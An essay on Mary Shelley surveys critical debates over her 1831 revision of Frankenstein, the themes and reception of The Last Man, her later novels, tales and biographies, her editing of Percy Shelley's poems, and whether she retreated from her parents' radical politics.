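In *Revising Frankenstein*, the critic Anne Mellor (1988) argued that Mary had changed her philosophy. By 1831 Mary had lost three children, her husband and Byron, and in August 1827 she told a friend that she felt the power of destiny pressing on her more every day. According to Mellor, the Victor of 1818 has real choices, since he could give up his experiment, look after the creature or protect Elizabeth, but in the 1831 edition he is a pawn of fate. An "Angel of Destruction" leads him to his first professor at Ingolstadt. When another professor, Waldman, lectures on chemistry, Victor hears "words of fate", and he describes his own mind as a mechanism whose keys someone else is pressing.

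An obvious reply is that Victor has every reason to blame fate, and readers need not believe him. Mellor answered that Elizabeth and Justine, who have nothing to excuse, also talk this way. Elizabeth writes that the same "immutable laws" govern the mountains and her contented home, and Justine speaks of submitting to Heaven. Neither passage supports Mellor much. Elizabeth is cheerfully saying that nothing at home ever changes, shortly before a murder destroys the household and proves her wrong. Justine is a religious girl about to be hanged, and trusting in God's will is quite different from believing in a blind destiny.

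Victor also talks about fate in the versions before 1831. In the cancelled Draft version of his childhood, he says that his taste for science "decided my destiny". In the 1818 text, he calls natural philosophy "the genius that has regulated my fate". In some of the sentences Mary added in 1831, he blames himself more. He calls the creature a living monument of his "presumption and rash ignorance", and says of his family's grief, "This also was my doing!"

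She also gave Victor a new reason for telling his story. Walton now declares that one man's life would be worth losing for the knowledge he seeks. Victor groans, asks whether Walton shares his madness, and promises that his tale will make Walton "dash the cup" from his lips. The warning would have little point if Walton had no choice. The revised novel as a whole doesn't support Victor's fatalism, though Mellor is right that he speaks of destiny far more often, and the 1827 letter suggests that Mary sometimes felt as he did.

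In the 1831 text, Elizabeth still dies at Evian, while she and Victor are on their way to Lake Como. Mellor mistakenly wrote that the death had moved to the shores of Lake Como, and connected this supposed change with Mary's memories of Italy.

Marilyn Butler, who edited the 1818 text in the 1990s, explained the changes differently. While Mary was writing *Frankenstein*, two London surgeons were quarrelling in public over what life is. John Abernethy held that something resembling electricity had to be added to matter to make it live. William Lawrence, a friend of the Shelleys, thought that life was just the working of an organised body. Lawrence's opponents accused him of irreligion, and he withdrew the lectures he had published in 1819. Butler believed that the 1818 novel dramatises this debate, and that Mary later made the book safer by playing down the science and giving Victor a more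 orthodox Christian conscience.

Some of the evidence supports this. Two reviewers in 1818 had complained that the novel leaned towards materialism, the view that only matter exists. The 1831 text omits the father's electrical experiments and references to steam and the air-pump, and Victor responds to Waldman's lecture by going back to his "ancient studies", meaning alchemy. Ketterer thought the 1818 text counts as science fiction but the 1831 text, without its Introduction, does not.

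But the 1831 edition still refers to the science of life, which is odd if Mary wanted to distance the novel from it. She reprinted Percy's 1818 Preface, which opens by citing Erasmus Darwin on whether such a creation is possible. Her own Introduction mentions both Darwin and galvanism. In the revised story, the visitor who explains the lightning also talks about galvanism, which Victor's father had not done when he explained it in 1818. Butler's argument works better for the religious language than for the science.

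Nora Crook defended the 1831 text in a 2000 essay. She thought critics had repeated guesses about Mary's growing conservatism until they took them for facts. In her view, Mary was trying to improve her style, and the two texts deserve equal respect, though she admitted the first has a starkness the second lacks. The note in the Thomas copy supports her, since Mary most heavily rewrote the chapters she had called tame and childish by 1823.

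The 1831 edition also contains political material that a cautious author would have left out. Elizabeth's letter about Justine still has Percy's lines praising republican Geneva, even though Mary had written in the Thomas copy that the letter needed rewriting. Elizabeth's new father is an Italian patriot who fought for his country's liberty and may have died in an Austrian dungeon, and Austria still ruled Milan in 1831.

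Elizabeth's speech in the prison is harder for Crook to explain. In 1818 she says that executioners, their hands still bloody, believe they have done a great deed, and she calls retribution a "Hateful name!" James considers the loss of this speech a crucial change and points out that one would expect such a speech from Godwin's daughter. Butler, reviewing a book by Chris Baldick in the London Review of Books, accepted his finding that the first critics judged the novel largely by what they thought of Godwin's politics. Mary may have cut the speech because it held up the scene, but the cut also removed an argument against retribution. On the whole, Crook's account explains more of the revision than Mellor's or Butler's, with this speech as the main exception.

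### What she said it meant

Mary Shelley never set out an interpretation of *Frankenstein*, and most of her surviving remarks about its meaning are brief. The earliest is a joke from April 1819, when she reminded Leigh Hunt that she had written a book "in defence of Polypheme", the one-eyed giant in the *Odyssey* who eats men and is blinded by Odysseus. At that time she was happy to describe the novel as taking the monster's side.

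In November 1823, a few weeks after seeing Peake's play, Mary Shelley wrote to the publisher Sir Richard Phillips that she greatly respected the faculty called mind. She feared that "no Frankenstein can so arrange the gases" as to produce thought, or even life. The remark is about science, not Victor's morals, but it suggests that she privately doubted the materialist view of life eight years before she revised the novel. The more religious tone of the 1831 edition therefore need not have been a concession to public opinion.

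The next remark concerns a speech that George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, gave in the House of Commons on 16 March 1824, during a debate on the treatment of slaves in the West Indies. Canning argued against freeing them at once. He said that a slave had a man's strength but a child's intellect, and that to release him would be to raise up a creature like the one in "a recent romance". Canning said the hero of that romance made a giant but could not give him any sense of right and wrong, and then recoiled from what he had made.

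Canning had the novel almost backwards. The creature has a strong sense of right and wrong. He secretly gathers firewood for the De Laceys, reads Plutarch and Milton, and thinks hard about virtue. He becomes violent after people repeatedly beat him and drive him away. An opponent of slavery could have used the same book to argue that cruelty makes people dangerous.

On 22 March Mary told her friend Edward Trelawny that Canning had complimented *Frankenstein* "in a manner sufficiently pleasing to me", and she was still pleased when she mentioned it to Byron's former lover Teresa Guiccioli in 1827. She was glad that a famous statesman had praised her book in Parliament, but she did not address his argument in either remark, so we cannot conclude that she agreed with his reading or his policy.

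Her best-known statement about the book's meaning is in the 1831 Introduction, where she describes the waking dream that she said inspired the story. She writes that the sight was frightful because nothing could be more frightful than a human attempt "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". "Mock" here means to imitate, with perhaps a hint of insult. In context, the sentence explains why the image terrified her and would terrify others, though people often quote it as the moral of the novel, that Victor sins by playing God.

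Still, she used religious terms that Percy had not used in the 1818 Preface, and she may have picked them up from the story's public. William Hone's 1819 parody had already accused Byron's circle of mocking "the inscrutable Almighty's plan", and Peake had called his play *Presumption*.

Percy Shelley drew a different moral from the novel. He wrote his review, *On "Frankenstein"*, probably early in 1818, but it did not appear until the *Athenaeum* printed it on 10 November 1832. In it he never calls the creature a monster, only a "Being", and he argues that the Being's crimes come from the way people treat him. His summary of the moral is "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked". He thought this applied to society at large, which often makes outcasts of the people best fitted to help it.

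Percy, one of the novel's first readers, believed that the creature's crimes followed inevitably from their causes, so he already found necessity in the 1818 text, where Mellor saw free choice. But he meant human causes, which people could change by behaving better. His reading is close to Mary's joke about Polypheme, and it also fits the revised novel, because she left the creature's account almost unchanged. In both editions, the creature tells Victor that he was once benevolent and that "misery made me a fiend".

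In February 1833, about three months after the *Athenaeum* published Percy's review of *Frankenstein*, Mary asked Ollier to tell her if the novel was going to press again, because she had a few lines to add to the Introduction. Robinson guessed that she may have wanted to quote the review. Colburn and Bentley's firm went on reprinting from the old plates, and nobody knows what the lines were.

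## What did she write after Frankenstein?

After *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley published five more novels, about two dozen tales, a travel book and most of the contents of five volumes of biography. She also edited Percy Shelley's poems. She wrote much of this for money to support their son Percy Florence, the only one of her children who grew up. Her most ambitious later book is *The Last Man* (1826), about a plague that leaves the narrator, as far as he can tell, alone on earth.

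### Sir Timothy's condition

Percy's father, Sir Timothy Shelley, was a wealthy baronet who had quarrelled with his son for years. Early in 1823 he offered to support his grandson if Mary gave the boy up, and she refused. When she returned to England that August, he gave her a small allowance as an advance against the estate.

In June 1824 she published *Posthumous Poems*, a volume of Percy's unpublished work, and his father, Sir Timothy, threatened to stop her allowance. She told Leigh Hunt in August that she'd had to withdraw the book, after more than 300 copies had sold, and promise not to bring Percy's name before the public again while his father lived. She saw no great harm in this, since Sir Timothy was over seventy, but he lived to be ninety, dying in April 1844.

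Her surname was also Percy's, and her later novels were credited on their title pages only as "by the Author of *Frankenstein*". Solnit, in *A Woman Out of Time*, concluded that Sir Timothy's terms forced her to publish anonymously. Those terms are only part of the explanation, because *Valperga* had carried the same words in February 1823, before he paid her anything. The words can't have hidden much either, as that year's edition of *Frankenstein* had her name on it. Sir Timothy still suspended her allowance for a time when reviewers of *The Last Man* identified the author as Mrs Shelley.

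### The leaves in the cave

*The Last Man* opens with an unnamed narrator and a companion exploring the coast near Naples on 8 December 1818, the day the Shelleys themselves made that trip. They climb through dark passages into a cavern strewn with leaves and bark, which are covered with writing in ancient languages and in modern English and Italian. The visitors decide they have found the cave of the Cumaean Sibyl, the prophetess of Roman legend. The companion later dies, and the narrator goes on deciphering the leaves alone, adding links where the fragments don't join.

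The story on the leaves is about Lionel Verney, the orphaned son of a ruined courtier, who grows up as a lawless shepherd boy in Cumberland. The last king of England abdicates in 2073 and the country becomes a republic under an elected Lord Protector. The king's son, Adrian, prefers the republic to a throne. He befriends Verney and introduces him to books, and Verney marries Adrian's sister Idris. Verney's own sister, Perdita, marries Lord Raymond, a brilliant and ambitious soldier.

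Raymond wins the Protectorship, gives it up when his marriage breaks down, and goes back to fight for the Greeks against the Turks. He dies in an explosion in Constantinople, which the plague has emptied. The disease reaches England soon afterwards and returns every summer. In 2096 the survivors head south, and by the time they reach Switzerland only four are alive: Verney, Adrian, Verney's small son and Raymond's daughter Clara. The boy dies of typhus, and Adrian and Clara drown in the Adriatic.

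Verney walks to Rome, where he spends a year writing his history and dedicates it to "the illustrious dead". On what he reckons to be New Year's Day, he carves the date 2100 on the topmost stone of St Peter's, then prepares to sail away with a sheepdog and copies of Homer and Shakespeare, in case anyone else is alive. Sussman (2003) pointed out in *Islanded in the World* that Verney's solitude takes up barely twenty of almost five hundred pages. The rest is about how a society collapses.

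The future setting of *The Last Man* is only lightly developed. People cross Europe by balloon, but slowly (six days from Ancona to Dieppe), and they still ride horses and argue about hereditary rank much as people did in the 1820s.

### Adrian, Raymond and the journal

Readers have long recognised Mary's friends in the main characters of *The Last Man*. Adrian, like Percy Shelley, is frail, bookish and generous, gives up the advantages of his birth and drowns in a storm at sea. Raymond, like Byron, is a proud and charismatic aristocrat who dies serving the Greek cause. Verney, who thinks himself the least of the group and survives to record the others' virtues, is in Mary's position.

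On 14 May 1824 she wrote in her journal that she could well describe the last man's feelings, since she felt she was "the last relic of a beloved race, my companions extinct before me". The next day she learned that Byron had died at Missolonghi in April. The entry shows that she had the subject in mind three months before her promise to Sir Timothy, so the ban on writing about Percy can't have given her the idea for the novel, though it was a good reason to put a portrait of him in it.

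An Oxford edition of February 2026, edited by the political theorist Eileen Hunt, prints *The Last Man* together with the journal Mary kept after Percy's death. The publisher's description, reproduced on The Portobello Bookshop's *The Last Man and The Journal of Sorrow* page, presents writing the novel as her way of resisting a suicidal depression. The journal makes this easy to believe. The characters based on Byron and Percy, Raymond and Adrian, are not faithful copies of them. Byron went to Greece to help free it, whereas Raymond wants to take Constantinople and subdue Asia. Unlike Percy, who never had to govern, Adrian takes charge of England when its Protector runs away and governs it well.

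### Is the novel against hope?

As Protector, Raymond plans to abolish poverty and banish disease, and Verney does not find this extravagant. Science has advanced so far that "machines existed to supply with facility every want of the population". A few years later, in the spring of 2093, the whole world is at peace. Adrian says that if the peace lasts twelve months "earth will become a Paradise", and that sickness will disappear along with poverty. Ryland, a politician who wants to abolish the nobility, tells him he is dreaming. An old astronomer, Merrival, agrees with Adrian about the paradise but expects it in a hundred thousand years. Verney then reads out a newspaper report that the plague has spread into Thrace and Macedonia.

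In *Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (2026), a Keats-Shelley Blog post shortened from her 2010 essay, Elisabetta Marino reads such scenes as an attack on William Godwin, Mary's father. Godwin had argued that once people were free of bad institutions, the power of the mind might end disease and even death. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly to refute him. According to Cameron (2012), in *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections*, the novel agrees with Malthus that human nature cannot be perfected and that the laws of nature apply to people as they do to every other living thing. But Malthus thought that food shortage was the main check on population and that a divine plan accounted for suffering, whereas Mary's survivors have far more than they can use and discover no such plan.

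She also used the plague for cruel political irony. As the owners die, poor people move into the palaces and take the carpets, carriages and libraries. "We were all equal now", Verney writes, and adds that death will soon make them more equal still. Ryland, the champion of the people, deserts his post and dies alone in a house stacked with food, while Adrian, the king's son, stays to look after everybody.

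The novel undermines the belief that progress is certain, but it does not reject reform or political hope. Adrian's hopes fail because of a disease. Raymond's fail because he hides from his wife that he is helping another woman, then resigns out of wounded pride. Before the plague, Verney says that people were unhappy only because they would not rouse themselves to overcome obstacles of their own making, a sentence Godwin could have written.

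### Lords of the creation

The passages on nature are more sweeping. Storms batter England for four months before the plague arrives, and Verney reflects that people call themselves "lords of the creation, wielders of the elements" although a scratch can kill any of them. He says they excuse the boast by telling themselves that the species, at least, will last. In the third volume, as given in Romantic Circles' online scholarly edition of *The Last Man*, he returns to the phrase: "now is man lord of the creation? Look at him--ha! I see plague!" He then bids farewell to "the giant powers of man", from navigation and engineering to music and the stage.

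This all happens in beautiful spring weather, and animals and plants come to no harm. Olivia Murphy, in the University of Sydney's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man is a prophecy of life in a global pandemic* (2020), contrasted this with Byron's 1816 poem "Darkness", in which the sun goes out and everything dies. In Mary's novel, other species flourish once the people have gone. Sheep graze on the Palatine Hill, and a buffalo walks down the Sacred Way. On his journey to Rome, Verney offers grass to a family of goats. When the male charges him, he picks up a rock to kill it, but throws it wide. He decides to live in a city because everything in the countryside seems to have forgotten mankind.

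Nobody in the novel discovers what causes the plague. Officials conclude that it does not pass from person to person like scarlet fever and may depend on the air, so they hardly know what laws to make. This poses a problem for two recent interpretations. Marino calls the novel a warning, because the Sibyl's leaves are only a prophecy and readers could still write a different ending. Hunt (2022), in *Mary Shelley's The Last Man*, reads it, along with *Frankenstein*, as a book about the problems people create by interfering with their environment. But no one makes the plague as Victor makes the creature. Raymond's war and the busy trade routes do expose people to the disease, but the novel never describes anything they could have done to stop it.

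Critics also disagree about how the novel treats race and empire. Ryland assures the English that the plague belongs to the East and never touches "the pale-faced Celt", but events soon prove him wrong. One of the first infected ships to reach England comes from Philadelphia. Even so, Alan Richardson placed the book firmly within British colonialist writing. Others think it criticises empire and the Enlightenment idea of "Man", a view that *Without Task*, an essay on race in the novel, traces back to Barbara Johnson's 1980 essay.

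Both sides can find support in Verney's narration. On his first page he says that England outweighed larger and more populous countries in "mental power". Later he catches the plague when a dying black man, whom he describes with disgust, clutches him in a dark room. He is the only character to recover, and the novel doesn't explain why. The plot refutes the claim to racial immunity, but Verney never quite gives up his sense of superiority.

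### Reviews, silence and revival

Henry Colburn published *The Last Man* in three volumes in January 1826, and it got the worst reviews of Mary's career. The *Monthly Review* blamed "a diseased imagination" and "a most polluted taste", a verdict that Time's *The Last Man* (2010) quotes in part. The *Literary Gazette* asked why she had not chosen the last woman, who would have been more distressed at having nobody to talk to. The subject was also overused by then. A French novel of 1805, Byron's "Darkness" and a poem by Thomas Campbell had all used it, and in 1826 Thomas Hood mocked it in a ballad about a hangman who hangs his only companion and then has nobody to hang him.

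The reviews startled her, and she promised Colburn something more popular next time, though she later named the novel among her favourites. After an unauthorised American edition in 1833, nobody reprinted it until the University of Nebraska Press in 1965. The novel has real defects, including the amount of courtship before the plague reaches England. Solnit thinks the florid style and conventional love affairs were concessions to the market, set around an utterly unconventional idea.

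Interest grew again during the Covid pandemic, and the bicentenary in 2026 confirmed the book's new standing. The programme for K-SAA's *2026 Curran Symposium*, a September conference at the University of Notre Dame, includes panels on environmental disaster, Greek independence and posthumanism, and a public interview with Emily St. John Mandel, whose novel *Station Eleven* follows the survivors of a pandemic. The British Association for Romantic Studies held an event for the book's bicentenary, where it launched a fifteen-volume Oxford edition of Mary Shelley's complete works, planned for 2029 to 2035.

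### The other novels and the tales

*Mathilda*, a novella, was Mary's first long piece of fiction after *Frankenstein*. She wrote it in 1819 and 1820, after two of her children died in Italy. In it, a dying young woman recalls how her father confessed he was in love with her and then drowned himself. Mary sent the manuscript to Godwin to publish, but he found the subject disgusting and kept it. It was not published until 1959. She returned to the story of a guilty, grieving daughter in "The Mourner", a tale for a Christmas annual. The publisher's notice for a 2025 paperback, posted on the blog Frankenstein and the Fantastic (2025), calls it a retelling of *Mathilda* in the context of transatlantic slavery.

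She wrote two historical novels, both about men who want to rule. *Valperga* (1823) turns the career of Castruccio Castracani, a fourteenth-century prince of Lucca, into the story of a likeable boy who becomes a tyrant. Mary invented his opponent, Euthanasia, a countess who governs her own small territory justly and loves Castruccio, but will not marry him if it means Florence losing its freedom. He takes her castle, and she drowns on her way into exile. *The Fortunes of Perkin Warbeck* (1830) is about the man who claimed Henry VII's throne by saying he was the younger of the princes in the Tower. Most historians have thought him an impostor. In the novel he really is the prince, but pursuing his claim still ruins him and many of his followers.

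Her last two novels are set in her own time and centre on daughters. In *Lodore* (1835), Ethel grows up with her father in the American wilderness. After he is killed in a duel, she marries a man who is hiding from his creditors, and her estranged mother finally gives up a fortune to rescue them. In *Falkner* (1837), an orphan stands by her adoptive father when he goes on trial for the death of a woman whose son she loves. She persuades the son to give up his revenge and keeps both men in her life.

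Two of the tales return to the science of *Frankenstein* in a lighter mood. "Roger Dodsworth" is based on an 1826 newspaper hoax about an Englishman thawed out of Alpine ice after more than 150 years, and Mary wonders what a man of Cromwell's time would make of modern politics. In "The Mortal Immortal", an assistant to the alchemist Cornelius Agrippa, whom Victor Frankenstein read as a boy, drinks an elixir he mistakes for a cure for love. He stops ageing at twenty while his wife grows old and jealous, and at 323 he is still unsure whether he can die.

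### Lives and travels

In the 1830s she also wrote for Dionysius Lardner's *Cabinet Cyclopaedia*, a series of inexpensive reference books. She contributed most of the biographies of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French writers, including Petrarch, Machiavelli, Cervantes and Voltaire. She researched them in several languages and made firm moral judgements. She admired Rousseau's prose but condemned him for leaving his children at a foundling hospital. Her last book, *Rambles in Germany and Italy* (1844), describes journeys with her son and his friends. It covers Italian politics as well as inns, galleries and scenery, and she wrote it partly to raise money for an Italian exile.

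### Editing Percy Shelley

*Posthumous Poems* (1824) contained the first printed texts of "Julian and Maddalo", "The Witch of Atlas" and "The Triumph of Life", which Percy left unfinished when he drowned. Mary had to work from his notebooks, where drafts run into one another and some lines are almost illegible.

By 1838 Sir Timothy would allow a collected edition, but he still forbade a biography. Edward Moxon published the *Poetical Works* in four volumes in 1839. In the preface Mary wrote, "I abstain from any remark on the occurrences of his private life", but she made an exception where the feelings they caused had inspired the poetry. She applied this exception broadly, adding notes on where Percy was living when he wrote, who was with him, what he was reading and how ill he was. She also arranged most of the shorter poems by year. When read in order, the notes come close to the biography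 Sir Timothy had forbidden.

Percy's friends attacked the edition at once because it left out the most openly atheist passages of *Queen Mab*, his early revolutionary poem. Mary had reluctantly agreed to the cuts because Moxon feared prosecution. Edward Trelawny was so angry that he sent his copy back. Mary restored the passages in a one-volume edition later the same year, and in 1841 a jury convicted Moxon of blasphemous libel.

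Modern critics have also complained that Mary misread words, joined fragments that Percy had not joined, and made him seem gentler and more unworldly than he was. The textual errors are real, though later editors have also struggled with the same notebooks. Donald Reiman, one of those editors, judged her by the standards of her time, when an editor's job was to give general readers a full record of a poet's career, not to establish an exact text. Betty T. Bennett, who edited Mary's letters, credited her with doing more than anyone to keep Percy's reputation alive.

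The charge that she hid Percy's politics is weaker. In her note on the poems of 1819, she wrote that he thought a clash between the two classes of society was inevitable and "eagerly ranged himself on the people's side".

### Did she give up her parents' politics?

Mary Poovey argued in 1984 that Shelley had narrowed her reforming politics to the home by the time she wrote *Lodore* and *Falkner*. Anne Mellor largely agreed. She thought Shelley had made the loving middle-class family her model for society, and in doing so had accepted slow change and the inequalities of such families.

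The best evidence for a retreat from radical politics is Mary's own journal. In October 1838, stung by friends who thought she should do more for "the good cause", she wrote that she was "not a person of Opinions". She respected her parents and Percy for their passion to reform the world but did not share it, and she found the radicals of the day violent and selfish. The 1831 *Frankenstein* is weaker evidence for either side, since she removed Elizabeth's attack on executioners but made Elizabeth the daughter of an Italian patriot.

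Bennett thought that Mary stayed committed to reform all her life and argued for it in other kinds of book. *Valperga* supports this view, because Euthanasia's good government is a political alternative to Castruccio's conquests. *Lodore* does too, through Fanny Derham, an educated woman who lives by her own principles and does not need a husband, much as Mary Wollstonecraft had recommended. Ronald Paul, in *The radical challenge of Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (2024), also cites Mary's notes of 1839, which reminded the public of Percy's radicalism when it might have preferred to forget it.

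Jane Blumberg questioned whether Mary had any early radicalism to retreat from. She argued that Mary was never as fervent as Percy and was already challenging his circle's ideas in *Frankenstein*. This reading fits the novels best. Victor, Castruccio and Raymond all sacrifice the people who love them to some great purpose, so Mary was concerned with family life long before *Falkner*, and she was criticising ambitious men as much as teaching women good behaviour.

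Mary's journal entry of 1838 is also less of a surrender than it first appears. She writes that although she has never written to vindicate the rights of women, she has "ever befriended women when oppressed", at some risk to herself. Six years later she expressed a political opinion in print, asking English readers in *Rambles* to sympathise with the Italians who wanted to be rid of Austrian rule. Sir Timothy had died a few months before the book came out, and the title page said "by Mrs. Shelley".
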